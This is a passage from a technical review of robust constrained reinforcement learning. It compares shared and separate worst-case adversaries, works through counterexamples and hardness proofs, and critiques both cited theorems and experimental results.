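If the operator will never try again, v and w are both 2, so an attempt now is worthwhile only if λ exceeds 3. If the operator will always try, v is 16/11 and w is 16/9, so λ only has to exceed 27/11, or about 2.45. At λ = 2.7, the best action now therefore depends on what the operator will do later. With a shared model it can't depend on that, because v and w are equal for the machine and the attempt is worthwhile whenever λ is above 1.

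Policy iteration, another standard method of dynamic programming, also fails for this reason. It repeatedly changes the policy to use an action that would improve the score if the policy stayed the same afterwards, until no such action exists. In an ordinary or robust process without a budget, it stops only at an optimal policy. Here, at λ = 2.7, it would stop at never trying, which scores 1.7, even though always trying scores about 1.75.

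The best decision also depends on past outcomes, because an attempt fails with probability 0.25 in the model used for reward and 0.75 in the model used for wear. Decisions after a failure therefore affect the wear more than the reward. After one failed attempt, trying again is worthwhile if λ > v/w; after one success, it is worthwhile only if λ > 9v/w. At λ = 2.7, the operator should try again after the failure but not after the success, whatever happens later. The history-dependent policy in the previous section, which keeps trying until the first success, follows the same pattern.

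The machine's reward-worst and cost-worst models are the same for every stationary policy the operator uses, so the difficulty remains even if we fix them in advance and the adversaries can't change them. The problem is then a multi-model Markov decision process, in which one policy must do well on a weighted sum of results from several models. According to Grand-Clément, such a sum reduces to an ordinary process if the models share their transition probabilities, but if those probabilities differ, the problem is NP-hard even with two equally weighted models.

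*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) searches only deterministic policies that may depend on the time step but not on the history. History-dependent policies can do better in principle, but in the paper's experiments, those found by existing algorithms did worse than the simpler policies found by the paper's method.

### No single-number equation can work

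Zhang and colleagues prove that no equation tracking one number per state has the properties that make dynamic programming useful.

Zhang and colleagues first construct an update rule that correctly evaluates any fixed policy. It computes the expected next value under a central model, then adds corrections for the two worst cases. But these corrections contain the policy's worst-case reward and constraint value, so to apply the rule in one state, we need to know what the policy does in all the others. They show that a form of policy iteration would converge if an oracle could find the best policy for this rule at each round. They then ask whether a better rule could make the oracle unnecessary.

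Their Theorem 5.4 concerns rules that take a policy π and a list of values u, one for each state, and return a new list. Such a rule is linear in the policy if it has the form

new value of s = Σ_a π(a|s) · f(u)(s,a),

where f doesn't depend on π. Linearity is what allows a greedy choice, since the best action in s is simply the one with the largest f(u)(s,a). The rule is a contraction if each application multiplies the distance between any two lists by at most γ, so that repeating it leads to a unique answer. The theorem states that no rule can be linear in the policy and also, for every policy, a γ-contraction towards the combined separate value.

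The proof compares two policies that act identically in some state s, so a linear rule treats them identically there. If the rule were also a γ-contraction towards the right values, the two policies' combined values in s could differ by at most γ times their largest difference in any state. One example that violates this bound therefore proves the theorem.

The printed example has a sign error. Zhang and colleagues require a minimum utility, V_g ≥ τ, but their Lagrangian is V_r − λ(V_g − τ), where V_r and V_g are the worst-case reward and utility. This penalises a policy for exceeding the minimum, so the term should be +λ(V_g − τ). Their pseudocode has the same sign and raises λ when the utility is above τ, which would be right for an upper limit on a cost.

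The counterexample in their Appendix C fails once the minus sign is corrected to a plus. It has two states and γ = 0.95, and its two policies differ only in the second state. Switching from one policy to the other raises both the worst-case reward and the worst-case utility by 20 in the second state. In the first state, it raises the worst-case reward by about 18.9 and the worst-case utility by 19. The appendix gives a smaller reward figure because it enters an immediate reward of 1 as 0. With the minus sign and λ = 1, the combined value changes by about −0.1 in the first state and not at all in the second, which violates the bound. With the plus sign, it changes by 18.9 + 19λ in the first state, and the bound allows 0.95 · (20 + 20λ) = 19 + 19λ, so there is no violation for any λ.

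The theorem is still true, and an example using the machine can replace the broken one. In this example, λ = 27/11 and the machine's first step is a separate state called "new", which works just like running. Both policies try to rest in the new state, but afterwards one never tries to rest and the other always does.

| State | v − λw if the operator never tries later | v − λw if the operator always tries later |
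|---|---|---|
| Running | −32/11 | −32/11 |
| Resting | −16/11 | −16/11 |
| New | −131/44 | −128/44 |

The policies act identically in the new state and have equal combined values in the other two, yet their values in the new state differ by 3/44. The bound would require this difference to be at most half of itself, which is impossible. The example has the correct sign because the utility is the time at rest, and its worst case is 2 minus the worst-case wear. The example also rules out contractions with any factor below 1, not just γ.

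The theorem does not rule out methods that keep reward and cost separate, such as the two-equation evaluation above. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether gradient methods or states that carry extra information could make the general problem tractable.

### When one model is worst for both

If one model is worst for both reward and cost under a given policy, a shared adversary can choose that model, so the policy scores the same as it would against separate adversaries. If this holds for every policy, the Bellman equation for r − λc also solves the problem with separate adversaries.

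Zhang and colleagues obtain such a case from contamination sets. In these, the next state follows a central model P₀ with probability 1 − β, and the adversary chooses it with probability β. The plausible next-state probabilities are

(1 − β)P₀(·|s,a) + βq, for any distribution q over the states.

An adversary who wants to lower the reward always uses its share to send the process to the state with the lowest value. In the equation for v − λw, the adversaries therefore contribute

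γβ ( min over s′ of v(s′) − λ · max over s′ of w(s′) ).

This term is the same for every state and action, but it still depends on the whole policy. Zhang and colleagues remove it by assuming an absorbing fail state, a state that the process can never leave, where reward and utility are both zero. Since rewards and utilities are never negative in their setting, no state is worse for either. Both adversaries then send the process there, and nothing after that adds to either total. With the sign corrected, the equation becomes

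v(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + λg(s,a) + γ(1 − β) Σ_{s′} P₀(s′|s,a) v(s′) },

where g is the utility per step. This is an ordinary Bellman equation under the central model with a shorter discount, γ(1 − β). In effect, the adversary raises the chance that the process stops after each step. In one of the paper's settings, γ is 0.95 and β is about 5%, so the discount falls to 0.90 and the total weight of all steps falls from 20 to 10. The minimum τ has to stay where it was, since it refers to a process with the original discount.

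It matters here that the constraint is a minimum on a utility. Under a cost budget, an absorbing state with no cost is the safest state. If a machine breaks down for good, for example, that is the worst outcome for output, but the machine stops wearing. Suppose β is 0.1 and we apply the shorter discount of 0.45 to wear as well. A machine that never rests would then appear to wear by 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82, which is within the budget of 17/9, or about 1.89. But the uncertainty set also includes the case where the machine never breaks down, and its wear is then 2, which exceeds the budget.

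A fail state is the worst state under a cost budget only if it incurs the highest possible cost, c_max, at every step. The utility c_max − c is then zero in the fail state, so the shorter discount is valid for this utility, though not for the cost itself.

Separate worst cases are also much easier to handle if the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards and costs are uncertain. Grand-Clément shows that the total reward is then linear in the reward function. If each state-action pair has its own independent range, the worst case for any policy is the lowest reward and the highest cost in every range, so the problem becomes an ordinary constrained process with those values. Even if the ranges are linked, the worst-case reward is concave in the occupancy measure and the worst-case cost is convex in it, so the problem remains a convex optimisation.

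### Finding the multiplier

So far λ has been fixed. Finding the dual optimum also requires minimising over λ, and the separate score has the advantage there.

For a fixed policy, the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost don't depend on λ. The separate score is therefore a straight line in λ, with slope d minus the worst-case cost. The dual function is the maximum of these lines at each λ, and a maximum of straight lines is convex. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a search can safely raise λ if the best policy is over budget and lower it if the policy is under. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm could get within ω of the optimum in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ω² if it were given the best policy in every round, but that policy is hard to find.

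With the penalty-worst score, each model gives a straight line in λ for a fixed policy. The adversary picks the lowest line at each λ, so the policy's score is concave. The dual function is the maximum of these concave functions over policies, so it need not be convex or concave. Its value at any given λ is easy to compute with the Bellman equation, but a search over λ can stop at a local optimum.

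Suppose an adversary sends a contractor to site A or site B, and the contractor then chooses whether to work fast or slowly. The cost budget is 1, and all amounts are discounted totals. At A, fast work earns 5 and costs 2, and slow work earns 3 and costs nothing. At B, fast work earns 6 and costs 2, and slow work earns and costs nothing. With one adversary, the dual function is the smaller of

max(5 − λ, 3 + λ) at site A and max(6 − λ, λ) at site B.

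With separate adversaries, it is the largest of 5 − λ, 4.5 − 0.5λ and λ, which correspond to a contractor who works fast at both sites with probability 1, 3/4 and 0, respectively.

| λ | Penalty-worst dual function | Separate dual function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both functions have their minimum of 3 at λ = 3, but the penalty-worst one also has a local minimum at λ = 1. When a search starts at λ = 0, the adversary picks site A and the contractor goes over budget, so the search raises λ. Just above λ = 1, the contractor switches to slow work at A and has no cost, so the search lowers λ. It settles at λ = 1 and returns 4 instead of 3.

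With one constraint, we can avoid this by trying many values of λ. The slope of the dual function lies between d minus the highest possible cost and d minus the lowest, so the function can't dip far between nearby values. If some policy is strictly safe in every model, the optimal λ also has an upper limit, so we only need to try finitely many values. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of constraints. With 100 values per multiplier, three constraints require solving the Bellman equation a million times.

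## How hard is the problem with separate worst cases?

No Bellman equation finds the best policy for the separate score, so most algorithms improve a policy in small steps. They compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each action probability, and change the policy in the direction that helps most. This works with one known model if the process can start in any state, because the gradient then gives a way to improve any policy that is not optimal. With separate adversaries, the reward and cost parts of the score each have their own gradient, often from different models.

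### Gradients that cancel

In 2025, Kitamura and colleagues proved that the two gradients can cancel at a bad policy, even if only two models are plausible. Their example has an objective cost to minimise and a constraint cost, with λ = 1. The process starts in one of four states with equal probability. The policy matters only in two of them, A and B. The other two just make P₁ the worst model for the objective and P₂ the worst for the constraint.

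In its simplest version, action a₁ in state A has an objective cost of 0 and a constraint cost of 1, and action a₂ has the reverse. In state B, both costs are 1 for either action. The process always moves from A to B. Under P₂, it then stays in B. Under P₁, a₂ keeps it in B and a₁ returns it to A. With a discount factor of 0.5, the worst-case totals are as follows.

| Policy | Objective cost | Constraint cost | Sum |
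|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₂ | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Always a₁ | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3 |

Suppose the current policy always chooses a₂. Choosing a₁ slightly more often in A lowers the objective cost under P₁ by exactly as much as it raises the constraint cost under P₂. Choosing a₁ slightly more often in B changes neither total, because returning to A does not lower the objective cost while the policy chooses a₂ there. The gradient is therefore zero and the algorithm stops. Switching fully to a₁ in both states would help, because under P₁ the process would keep returning to A, where the objective cost would now be zero. This would lower the objective cost by 0.5 and raise the constraint cost by only 0.25.

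Kitamura and colleagues then shift some of the costs by a small amount δ in favour of a₂. Every small change of policy now raises the score, so always choosing a₂ is a strict local minimum. Its score is still higher than that of always choosing a₁, by γH/4 − 3δH/4, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all steps. The theorem states a difference of at least 3γH/16, or about 0.19 at this discount factor, which requires δ = γ/12. The printed proof sets δ = γ/4, which gives only γH/16, but the theorem holds with the smaller δ. The theorem also shows that λ = 1 is an optimal multiplier for some budget, so the bad local minimum is not caused by a poorly chosen multiplier.

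Similarly, for the machine with any λ between about 2.01 and 3, never trying to rest and always trying to rest are both local maxima of the separate score. An algorithm that starts near the worse one will stay there, except at λ = 27/11, where the two tie.

### Following one gradient at a time

To avoid adding the gradients, Kitamura and colleagues use what optimisers call the epigraph form. Stated for rewards, it fixes a target t and looks for the policy that minimises

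max { t − min over P of V(π,P), max over P of C(π,P) − d },

which is the larger of the reward shortfall and the cost overrun. If the minimum is zero or less, some safe policy guarantees t, so the algorithm raises the target. Otherwise it lowers the target. For the machine and a target of 1.75, the best choice is x ≈ 0.41, which still leaves a shortfall and an overrun of about 0.014 each, so the target is too high. The search ends at 1.7, the true optimum. The method needs no multiplier, so it has no duality gap, and each step follows the gradient of only one quantity, whichever is larger at the time.

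The paper claimed that the inner problem has no bad local minima, and concluded that the algorithm gets within ε of the optimum after a number of worst-case evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. An erratum at the top of the current version withdraws this guarantee. The proof fails at policies where the shortfall and the overrun are equal. Suppose a small increase in x raises one and lowers the other at the same rate. Each quantity could be reduced on its own, but any small change in x raises the larger of the two. The proof treated the two slopes, +1 and −1, as interchangeable with the set of all their averages, which includes zero. The conflict between gradients therefore returns whenever the two quantities tie. For the machine, such a tie is the true minimum, but in general it need not be. The epigraph form is still correct, but the paper no longer provides a reliable method for solving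 the inner problem.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, the 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues, gives an example of a bad tie. The example has one cost, no budget, a discount factor of 0.9 and two plausible models, P₁ and P₂. The process starts in state A or B with probability 0.45 each, and otherwise in a third state that costs 1 per visit. Under P₁, action a₁ leads to A from either A or B, while action a₂ leads from A to the costly state but keeps the process in B if it is already there. P₂ is the same with A and B swapped.

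A policy that always chooses a₁ never enters the costly state after the start, so its worst-case cost is 0.1. Always choosing a₂ costs 0.505 under either model, yet this policy is a strict local minimum. If it is changed to choose a₁ in A with a small probability x, the cost under P₁ falls by about 0.04x, because the process reaches the costly state a little later. But under P₂, the process spends most of its time in A, where a₂ is safe. Choosing a₁ sends it to B, where a₂ leads to the costly state, and this raises the cost by about 7.3x. Choosing a₁ in B with a small probability has the same effects with the models reversed. Kitamura and colleagues prove that an algorithm that starts at the policy of always choosing a₂ and takes small enough steps stays near it.

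The two models in this example do not form a rectangular set, but a small construction produces the same bad local minimum with a rectangular set and a single constraint. The construction adds a step after every action, in which the adversary chooses between two intermediate states. The first state adds K to the objective cost and then continues according to P₁, and the second adds K to the constraint cost and then continues according to P₂. Since every action now takes two steps, the new discount factor has to be the square root of the old one. If K is large enough, the objective's adversary always chooses P₁ and the constraint's adversary always chooses P₂. Every policy incurs K equally often, so K only adds a constant to each total. If the budget and the target are set so that the two quantities tie when the policy always chooses a₂, the inner problem of the epigraph form has the same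 bad local minimum as before.

The 2026 paper also proves that bad local minima cannot occur if the process can start in any state and each policy has only one worst-case transition model. This covers problems with several costs under one known model, so conflicting costs alone do not create bad local minima. A second condition that rules them out covers a single worst-case cost with an uncertainty set that is rectangular by state-action pair. It is an open question whether the same holds for sets that are rectangular only by state.

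### Deciding whether a safe policy exists

The 2026 paper shows that no efficient algorithm can solve the general problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With a finite list of models and one cost, finding a policy within ε of the best worst case is NP-hard for any ε below γ³/(2(1 − γ)). The second result covers several costs, each with its own worst-case model, and sets that are rectangular by state-action pair. Finding a policy whose largest worst-case cost is within ε of the minimum is then NP-hard for any ε below γ²/(2(2 − γ)). In the same setting, even deciding whether any policy satisfies all the constraints is NP-hard.

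The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Given N true-or-false variables and M clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the task is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. Nobody knows an efficient general method for this, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

Kitamura and colleagues turn the puzzle into a robust process. From the starting state, the adversary sends the process to one of M clause states. The policy then picks one of the three variables in that clause. The process moves to that variable's state and stays there, and the policy chooses "true" or "false" at each step. Each clause has its own cost function, which, with γ = 0.5, is 2/3 in that clause's state and zero in the other clause states. In the state of a variable that appears in the clause, the cost is 2/3 per step if the policy's choice makes the clause true, and 1 if it doesn't.

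The adversary for each cost maximizes that cost by sending the process to the matching clause. The discounted total is then 2/3 if the policy picks a variable whose value makes the clause true, and 5/6 otherwise. If every budget is 2/3, an assignment that makes all clauses true gives a policy that satisfies every constraint.

Randomising doesn't help if no assignment makes every clause true. If we round each variable to the value that the policy chooses more often, at least one clause is false. Whichever variable the policy picks from that clause, it chooses the wrong value at least half of the time. The total for that clause is therefore at least 3/4, which is 1/12 over budget. Finding a policy with an error below 1/12 would therefore solve the puzzle.

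For several costs and a rectangular set, the theorem's limit on ε stays below 1/2 even as γ approaches 1 and the largest possible total grows without bound. The theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient method whose error is, say, 1% of that total.

The proof also depends on policies being stationary. A policy that remembered which clause state it came from could give the same variable different values for different clauses, and so meet every budget. The result does not imply that checking a given policy is hard.

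### Why a shared adversary makes it easier

With fixed multipliers and a penalty-worst model, the 3-SAT process is an ordinary robust Markov decision process, which value iteration solves. The computation is easier because the problem is weaker, since the dual optimum in effect assumes an operator who knows the model. In the 3-SAT process, this operator knows which clause the adversary has chosen and only has to make that clause true, which is always possible. The costs of the other clauses then stay below 2/3 whatever the policy does. The dual therefore shows no obstacle, even when the puzzle has no solution.

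With separate adversaries and equal multipliers, a policy with the best score makes as many clauses true as possible, and finding such a policy is NP-hard.

### One constraint

The reduction needs one cost for every clause, so the number of constraints grows with the size of the puzzle. It does not establish how hard the problem is when the number of constraints is fixed, for example at one.

With one constraint and a rectangular uncertainty set, it is easy to decide whether a safe policy exists. The reward can be ignored, and minimising the worst-case cost is an ordinary robust Markov decision problem.

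Finding the best safe policy involves deciding whether one policy can meet both a cost limit and a reward target, each under its own worst-case model. Whether this problem is NP-hard for stationary policies seems to be open.

For a fixed multiplier, however, the problem is hard even with one constraint. The construction with the large amount K can force the reward adversary to use one of two models and the cost adversary to use the other. This turns the two-model problem that Grand-Clément lists as NP-hard into one with separate adversaries, a rectangular set and a single constraint. Maximising the separate score is therefore also NP-hard, for whichever class of policies the two-model result covers. This rules out an efficient general method for the inner step of the multiplier approach, but other approaches to the constrained problem might still be efficient.

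### What recent algorithms still guarantee

Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm without multipliers, called Rectified Robust Policy Optimization. At each step it computes the current policy's worst-case reward and worst-case constraint values. If a constraint value falls short by more than a tolerance, the next update improves that value. If the reward has dropped too far below its current target, the update improves the reward. If everything is within tolerance, the algorithm saves the policy and resets the target to that policy's worst-case reward.

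Their theorem bounds the error by the size of the uncertainty set. Let c be the largest total variation distance between the next-state probabilities of any two plausible models, for any state-action pair. For the machine, c is 0.5, the width of the range for p. After T steps, the expected shortfall from the best guaranteed reward is of order

1/√T + c,

and the permitted constraint violation is of the same order. Further training shrinks the first term but not the second. The theorem also assumes accurate worst-case evaluations, and that every policy visits every state often enough under its worst-case model.

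An earlier version of the paper left out c. Ma and colleagues added it after a discussion on the reviewing site OpenReview exposed an invalid step in the proof. They also note that an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty should have a similar bound. This is because changing the model by c can change a total by at most γc/(1 − γ)² if each step's reward or cost is between 0 and 1. For the machine this limit is 1, half of the largest possible total. The policy designed for p = 0.5 alone exceeds the wear budget by about 0.05 in the worst case, so it easily satisfies such a loose guarantee. The theorem is informative when the plausible models are close together, but it does not show that the robust algorithm is safer than an ordinary one.

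Ganguly claims a stronger result for the objective described earlier, which minimises the larger of the scaled main cost and the worst overrun. If the optimal policy stays within every limit by a known margin ξ, the algorithm should find a policy that satisfies all constraints and is within ε of the optimum after a number of iterations proportional to 1/(ξ²ε²). Without a known margin, Ganguly claims that the policy violates the constraints by at most ε after about 1/ε⁴ iterations. Each iteration changes the policy along the gradient of whichever quantity is larger, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy. The method needs no search over targets.

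This guarantee conflicts with the hardness result. In the 3-SAT process with γ = 0.5, every budget can be raised from 2/3 to 17/24, halfway to 3/4. If the puzzle has a solution, some policy then meets every budget with a margin of 1/24. If it has none, every policy still exceeds at least one budget. The main cost can be set to zero, so any policy that meets the budgets is optimal. Neither ξ nor ε has to shrink as the puzzle grows, and each iteration takes little computation. An algorithm with the claimed rate would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently, unless the constants omitted from the rate grow faster than any polynomial.

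Any proof of the guarantee must show that descent on the larger of several worst-case quantities never ends at a bad policy, and the 2026 paper refutes this property. The problem doesn't depend on having many constraints. Ganguly's objective also takes a maximum, so the one-constraint trap carries over if the budget makes the two quantities equal there. The algorithm may still work well in practice, and a separate check can confirm that a policy it returns is safe, but the general claim of near-optimality is not reliable.

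Ganguly and Ghosh avoid the conflict by comparing their policy with a weaker standard. Their algorithm adds the utility still required to the state, so that the policy can react to what it has already collected, and then works backwards from the end of an episode, solving a small linear programme for each combination of state and remaining requirement. It learns from a simulator of the central model. The number of samples it needs is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

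S · A · H⁵ / ε²,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is here the number of steps in an episode. With high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the required utility by at most ε, even against an adversary that can change the model at every step.

The reward, however, is only guaranteed to come within ε of the best reward among policies that meet the requirement in every possible run. Ganguly and Ghosh explain that the best policy for the expected requirement is too hard to compute to serve as the benchmark. The benchmark they use instead can be far below the optimum. It is zero in their example with the risky action, and it would not exist for the machine's wear budget.

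## What have experiments compared?

Few of the training algorithms have a valid guarantee, so it matters how their policies perform in practice. Researchers usually train a policy, run it in altered versions of the simulator, and report its reward and how far its cost exceeds the limit. The result depends on which versions they test and how they combine the two numbers.

Suppose we test two of the machine's policies at p = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. One is the best stationary policy with separate adversaries (x = 8/17), and the other is the best one under the reward-worst rule (x = 8/51).

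| Policy | Mean reward | Mean overrun | Largest overrun | Score, weight 3 | Score, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 8/17 | 1.793 | 0 | 0 | 1.793 | 1.793 |
| x = 8/51 | 1.925 | 0.036 | 0.073 | 1.817 | 1.745 |

The last two columns give the penalised return, a common summary in this field. It is the reward minus a fixed weight times the overrun, with no credit for unused budget. The policy that breaks the budget scores best at a weight of 3, and stops doing so only when the weight exceeds about 3.7. The largest overrun is the only column that tests whether the constraint holds for every plausible model. It gives the right answer here because the sample happens to include the worst machine, p = 0.75.

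### Three shared adversaries in one algorithm

In 2023, Bossens trained policies against the reward-worst, cost-worst and penalty-worst models. All three versions find the worst model by sorting the possible next states, and use the same uncertainty set, budget and number of training episodes. For comparison, a fourth version replaces the sorting with a learned penalty-worst adversary, and a fifth ignores the uncertainty and trains on the estimated model.

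In the inventory task, a shop buys items for 2.49 and sells them for 3.99, and the cost counts items ordered above a purchasing limit. The tests use nine demand distributions. The other two tasks use a five-by-five grid, where an agent must reach the opposite corner. The "grey grid" has six grey cells that cost 1 per visit. The "red grid" has seven grey cells that cost 0.1 and four red cells that cost 1. The grid tests make moves fail more or less often, redirect some moves at random, or send failed moves in a harmful direction. The table gives penalised returns with a weight of 500, where higher is better.

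| Test | Reward-worst | Cost-worst | Penalty-worst, sorted | Penalty-worst, learned | Estimated model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,843 ± 1,568 | −7,812 ± 2,148 | 32 ± 26 | −3,059 ± 1,342 | −3,977 ± 1,244 |
| Grey grid, failed moves | −4,826 ± 4,538 | −200 ± 0 | −191 ± 9 | −77 ± 20 | −134 ± 20 |
| Grey grid, redirected moves | −4,751 ± 3,966 | −735 ± 312 | −274 ± 82 | −72 ± 19 | −124 ± 19 |
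| Red grid, failed moves | −276 ± 224 | −31 ± 8 | −317 ± 282 | −48 ± 10 | −259 ± 218 |
| Red grid, harmful failures | −1,825 ± 392 | −1,259 ± 101 | −1,451 ± 222 | −1,437 ± 107 | −1,682 ± 421 |

On both grids, reward-worst training scored below both cost-worst training and training that ignored the uncertainty, as expected if reward-worst training checks the cost under the wrong model. The evidence is weak, however. If the ± values are standard errors, as in the paper's plots, one bad run out of 20 could account for nearly all of the reward-worst method's deficit on the grey grid.

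The inventory result is the opposite, with cost-worst training doing much worse. Its score corresponds to an average overrun of roughly 16 items, on a budget of about 9.5 items per episode (Bossens scales the budget up because the tests don't discount). But the shop can avoid this cost entirely by ordering less, whatever the demand, so an overrun that large reflects a failure of training and isn't evidence against the cost-worst formulation.

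The cost-worst score on the grey grid was exactly −200 for a different reason. Episodes there last at most 200 steps, and Bossens reports that none of the sorting methods found a path to the goal. The agent seems to have stayed within budget by avoiding the grey cells, without ever reaching the goal. With the learned adversary, the agent earned about as much as one trained with no budget and still kept its cost below the limit. Bossens attributes this to the gradual training.

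The two penalty-worst columns have the same objective, but their scores differ by about 3,000 on inventory, and their order reverses on the grey grid. In these tasks, the method of searching for the worst model sometimes affected the scores more than the definition of "worst" did.

Some of the test models also lie far outside the uncertainty set. For the red grid, Bossens estimated the model from data in which every move succeeded. The allowed distance α is at most 0.085, so at most about 4% of moves can fail under any model in the set, whereas half of them fail in the test with harmful failures. The redirected moves on the grey grid are also outside the set, since they shift 80% of the probability and the set allows at most 35%. These tests are useful for measuring how well a policy copes with unplanned conditions, but no formulation guarantees performance under such conditions, and the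 scores are averages over the test models rather than worst cases.

### Robust reward, robust cost or both

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) tested separate worst cases on simulated robots in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, the paper that introduced the R3C objective described earlier. The six tasks included swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk, and each had a limit on how often the robot could break a safety rule. Each task had three training simulators that differed in one physical property, such as the mass of the pole or the length of a leg.

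The experiments used two existing learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, as the base for every version. The table gives averages over all tasks and test simulators. The maximum reward per episode is 1,000.

| Worst case applied to | Return, D4PG | Overrun, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overrun, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
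| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Taking the worst case for cost alone reduced the overrun by almost 40%, while taking the worst case for reward alone hardly changed the overrun. Taking both lowered it only slightly more than cost alone. These results fit the earlier argument that only the cost adversary matters for safety. Compared with cost alone, taking both also raised the return by 50 points with D4PG and by 78 with DMPO, but these differences are about as large as their ± values (57 to 84), and each result averages only five training runs.

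The overruns are still large, averaging 0.10 when the limit is 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks. They don't refute the formulation, because the tests again go beyond the training set, with 39 of the 55 test settings outside the range that the three training simulators span. For the quadruped, for instance, the longest shin in training is 0.70, and the test shins run from 0.85 to 1.2. Mankowitz and colleagues did not report the largest cost over the three training simulators, which the constraint in their objective limits.

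Their training also only approximates the two worst cases. The agent always acts in the standard simulator, and the other simulators only supply the next state for each step, so the agent never reaches the states that follow several bad steps in a row. On one walking task, the policies trained with a worst-case cost still stayed well below the limit, even in an unfamiliar simulator, and the paper suggests they may be too conservative.

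A milder version, run only with D4PG, used the average reward over the three simulators instead of the worst, but still used the worst cost. Its reward of 723 and overrun of 0.12 were close to the fully robust version's, but it did worse when the changes to the simulator were large.

Neither of these early studies compares a shared adversary with separate ones. All of Bossens's versions use one model at a time, and no version from Mankowitz and colleagues requires reward and cost to share a worst-case model. We can't combine the two studies' results either, because their tasks, algorithms and penalties differ.

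### Penalty-worst training with better optimisers

Later experiments by Bossens and Nitanda gave more mixed results for penalty-worst training. In the August 2025 version of their paper, they trained several algorithms with and without a penalty-worst adversary. The main one is mirror descent policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy. They also tried an "augmented" form, which adds the latest constraint violation to the multiplier so that it changes more smoothly.

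The three tasks are balancing a pole on a cart with a limit on the cart's average speed, managing one inventory, and managing three inventories with a constraint on each. The table gives penalised returns after the longer training runs. Each cell shows the mean over the test models, followed by the lowest score for any of them.

| Task | Standard model | Penalty-worst | Standard model, augmented | Penalty-worst, augmented |
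|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 36 / −18 | 37 / 12 | 35 / −28 | 37 / 13 |
| One inventory | −838 / −939 | −933 / −1,118 | −838 / −939 | −838 / −940 |
| Three inventories | −1,139 / −5,469 | −2,198 / −5,526 | −1,146 / −4,664 | −928 / −3,118 |

On the pole task, the adversary barely changed the mean but raised the lowest score considerably, which is the effect one would want from robust training. With three inventories it helped the augmented form and hurt the plain one. With one inventory it brought no benefit, and the plain form did worse with it. (The text of the paper names this version the top performer on that task, but the paper's own table places it about 94 points behind.)

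The single inventory is not a good test of safety. Almost every constrained method ended at −838, which implies an average overrun of about 1.8 where the limit is zero. These methods may all have found the same policy, and there may be no policy that meets the constraint.

The optimiser can also matter more than the adversary. On the pole task, a simpler Monte Carlo method had the highest minimum score after long training, and the adversary made almost no difference to it (21.9 with, 21.6 without). After a tenth as much training, both versions were far behind mirror descent.

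Bossens and Nitanda tested more systematically than the earlier studies. They moved every uncertain parameter towards one end of its range or the other, in all combinations and at 11 levels of distortion, up to the corners of the uncertainty set. Their lowest score is therefore more informative than a mean over a few arbitrary changes, but they warn that it may miss the worst case, since a policy's highest cost need not occur at a corner. Their means give a lot of weight to mild changes, because the shift grows with the square of the distortion level. Level 0.5, for example, moves a parameter only a quarter of the way to its limit.

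They also report a "signed" score, which adds credit for unused budget. They reason that a policy with a margin in the tested models is more likely to be safe in an untested one. But the credit can hide violations, as it does in the three inventories. There, the augmented method without an adversary has a mean signed score of 6,319, against 5,684 for the one with the adversary. Without the credit, the method with the adversary scores higher. In one test model, the overruns of the method without an adversary add up to more than 9, yet its signed score is still at least 1,556, because unused budget on one constraint, or in one run, offset an overrun elsewhere.

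### Five constraints and an exact test

Kitamura and colleagues used small random problems, in which they could compute the worst-case cost of a policy over the whole uncertainty set. Of the four studies, only theirs measured whether the constraint holds for every plausible model.

Each problem has five constraints. In one setting, the uncertainty set is a list of five random models. In another, it is a rectangular set that contains all next-state probabilities within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of a central model. A third setting has a single known model, for comparison. The budgets are set so that a safe policy always exists, so any failure to find one is due to the algorithm.

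They compared their own epigraph method with a multiplier method, both using separate worst cases. For the multiplier method, they examined the current policy at each round and also an average of all policies so far. With the list of five models, the averaged policy failed to meet the constraints. With the rectangular set, the current policy failed. The epigraph method quickly found a safe policy with a low objective cost in all three settings, on average over 10 random seeds. These runs are still informative even though the paper has withdrawn its general guarantee, but they come from one family of random problems. (The axis label on the plots names only the first constraint, although the caption treats the plotted value as showing whether all the constraints hold.)

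The failures are partly due to averaging the policies' action probabilities, rather than to using separate worst cases. The averaged policy also missed the optimum when the model was known, where there is no adversary and no duality gap, but averaging the occupancy measures gave a nearly optimal policy. Averaging action probabilities also differs from drawing one of the policies at random, as Zhang and colleagues' algorithm does. For the machine, an even draw between never and always trying to rest guarantees a reward of about 1.73. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives x = 1/2, which guarantees only 1.68.

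The current policy's failure with the rectangular set could come from a duality gap, from gradients that cancel, or from a multiplier that keeps switching between safe and unsafe policies. The experiment was not designed to tell these apart. It also can't show whether a shared adversary would have done better, because both methods use separate ones.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies switches between shared and separate adversaries while keeping the algorithm, uncertainty set and budget fixed. Bossens comes closest, and would have needed only one more version of the algorithm to make this comparison, in which the reward part of each update uses the model that is worst for reward and the cost part uses the model that is worst for cost.

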